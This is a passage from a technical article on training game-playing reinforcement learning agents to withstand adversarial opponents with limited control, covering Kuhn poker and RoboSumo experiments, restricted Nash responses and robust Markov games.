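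Kakade and Langford's remedy of starting some training games from other states makes the coefficient finite, but weakens the guarantee for the ordinary start by a known factor. If half of the games begin in the ordinary way and the rest are spread over all the states, the guarantee bounds the average shortfall over all these starts by δ. No start can have a negative shortfall, so the shortfall from the ordinary start is at most 2δ.

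Finally, the guarantee is an average over training, and the last policy may be one of the worse ones, so the algorithms output a policy drawn at random from those seen during training. With constant learning rates, at least half of those policies have a shortfall of at most 2δ. The average measures each policy against its own worst attacker, so an attacker gains nothing by learning which policy was drawn.

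### Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithms in two very different games. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game so small that a search of the game tree can find the worst attacker. The victims used neural networks and two standard gradient methods. Training against the attacker found by search was the fastest and most consistent approach, and it reached the lowest exploitability. Training the attacker and victim at different speeds came close if the attacker learned sufficiently faster. Both approaches did better than training the two at equal speeds.

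In RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest, no search can find the worst attacker. The victims trained for 30 million steps, and then a new attacker trained against each one for 20 million steps. Victims trained with two learning speeds held these attackers to lower scores than victims trained with equal speeds, by self-play or by fictitious play, in which an agent learns against its opponent's average past behaviour.

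The next table gives the new attackers' scores when the budget in the attack differed from the budget in training. A draw counts as half a win.

| Budget in the victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every defended victim did better than the undefended ones, against which full-control attackers scored 0.90. In each column, attackers scored lowest against the victim trained for that budget.

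Underestimating the attacker's budget did more harm than overestimating it. The victim trained at 0.3 allowed a full-control attacker 0.21 more than the victim trained for full control did. In the opposite case, where a victim trained for full control was attacked at 0.3, the difference was only 0.06. A designer who doesn't know the budget might choose 0.7, since that victim is never more than 0.03 behind the best in any column. But the table doesn't report variation between runs, and differences this small could be noise. It also has no column for a budget of 0, so any loss in performance from the defence when nobody attacks is unknown.

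The victim trained for full control performs almost equally well at all three budgets. It seems to have learned not to rely on its opponent's behaviour, which protects it from the attacker but also stops it from exploiting the benign policy's weaknesses.

The RoboSumo scores don't certify any of the victims, because each score shows only how one attacker did after 20 million steps. The exact calculation rules out every attacker within the budget for one particular victim. Theorem 5.3 guarantees that tabular training approaches the most robust policy, but that policy may still be easy to beat.

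In a symmetric contest, an attacker with full control can score 0.50 by copying the victim, so no victim can hold the best attacker below that. The 0.50 in the bottom right corner therefore means that either this victim is close to perfect or its attacker was not very good. The Go programs beat all their old attackers and then lost to new ones, which is a reason to suspect that the attacker here was weak.

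### Other places to put the limit

Several related methods also plan for a limited departure from expected behaviour. They differ in what may depart.

| Method | What may vary | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Action-robust learning | The agent's own action, with a fixed probability at each step | Convergence to the best worst-case value |
| Restricted Nash response | The opponent's strategy, in a fixed share of games | No strategy that is equally safe does better against the expected opponent |
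| Data biased response | The opponent's action, with a separate probability at each decision | The best worst case over a set of prior beliefs, for one way of setting the probabilities |
| Robust Markov games | The transition probabilities, within a set distance | A minimum value, if the true game is within that distance |

Action-robust learning is the simplest to solve. In the version where Tessler and colleagues let an adversary replace the agent's action with probability α, the best worst-case value satisfies

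W(s) = (1 − α) max_a q(s, a) + α min_a q(s, a),

where q(s, a) is the return from action a followed by best play on both sides. Only one of the two acts at each step, so neither has to guess what the other is about to do, and the agent never needs to randomise. Tessler and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between the agent's best response and a one-step improvement by the adversary, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. A victim that moves at the same time as its opponent may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. That is why Liu and colleagues needed a different algorithm.

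In simulated robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues found that training against the adversary improved performance even when nobody interfered. So making an agent robust doesn't always worsen its performance without interference, at least if its ordinary training leaves room for improvement. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) covers agents that must learn the rules as they play. The number of samples its algorithm needs grows at the best possible rate.

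### Trusting a model of the opponent, up to a point

Poker researchers arrived at partial control while looking for ways to exploit an opponent's habits without becoming easy to exploit themselves. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, assume that the opponent follows a known model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the agent. The agent's best strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

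The draw happens once per hand, before play begins, and the agent can't see its outcome. This matches an attacker that takes over whole games with probability 1 − p, rather than one that gets a new chance to take over at every step.

The guarantee in the table depends on drawing once per hand. A strategy's worst result in the modified game is then a weighted average, p times its result against the model plus 1 − p times its worst-case result. The restricted Nash response maximises this average, so no strategy that is at least as safe can do better against the model. If the draw happens at every decision, the worst result is no longer a weighted average of the two, and the argument fails.

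Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player that always folds loses 750. An approximate best response to a program called PsOpti4 won 137 against it but lost 129 on average across eight opponents. A restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 won 85 against it and 43 on average across the eight opponents.

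Two of the opponents, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted Nash responses to S1399 and S1239 won 105 and 111 respectively. Planning for a less predictable opponent therefore removed most of the loss caused by a slightly wrong model.

However, the method could backfire if the model came from too little data. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, trusting the model more made the agent easier to exploit and less successful against the real opponent. This was partly because the model contained assumed default behaviour for situations missing from the data.

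Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, makes a random draw at every decision, with a separate probability for each situation the opponent can be in. This is Liu and colleagues' attacker with a budget that varies from state to state. One rule they propose sets the budget to 1/(n + 1) after n observations of the opponent in that situation. The budget is 1 in a situation nobody has observed and 0.01 after 99 observations.

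This kind of budget addresses the blind spot in version C, where the benign game never visits the exposed state. With a budget of 0.01 in the working state and 1 in the exposed state, the exact worst-case loss rises from 0.96 points to 49.25.

### When the rules themselves may change

In a robust Markov game, the uncertainty is in the transitions. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) lets the next-state distribution for each state and joint action change by up to a fixed total variation distance, while the rewards stay the same. Each agent maximises its value under the worst transitions in that range.

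The motivating example is a game between a fisherman and the police, set in two cities that differ only in one parameter, which is 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other. Under ordinary Nash equilibria, the fisherman loses his licence in one city and is never punished in the other. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cities.

Shi and colleagues also prove how many simulator samples are enough to find a robust equilibrium, a number that grows with the product of all the agents' action counts. Their lower bound on the samples any method needs grows only with the largest of these counts. With five agents and ten actions each, the product is 10,000 times the largest count.

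In the example games, using the same method against a changed opponent can underestimate or overestimate the harm. A policy change of ε moves the victim's induced transitions by at most ε, so the victim could plan for every set of transitions within ε of the benign ones. But in version B with ε = 0.01, the victim loses 1.96 points under the worst of these transitions and 2.90 against a real attacker, because the harmful action also lowers the immediate reward. Letting every reward fall by up to ε as well raises the planned-for loss to 2.94, which safely covers the real one.

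In version C, the victim loses 49.75 points under the worst permitted transitions, but the opponent can cause a loss of at most 0.96. The permitted transitions include a direct jump from the working state to permanent failure, which no action by the opponent could cause. A limit on the opponent's policy excludes such jumps because it allows only transitions that the opponent's actions can produce.

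Learning such a policy is harder without a simulator. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only by playing the unchanged game. The worst transitions within a total variation limit may lead to states the unchanged game never reaches, so the agents get no data about them. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which every learning algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Any guarantee of slower growth under a total variation limit has to exclude games like this one.

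They also give an algorithm for limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These limits forbid any transition that is impossible in the unchanged game, so they avoid this difficulty and also exclude the attackers in versions A, B and C.
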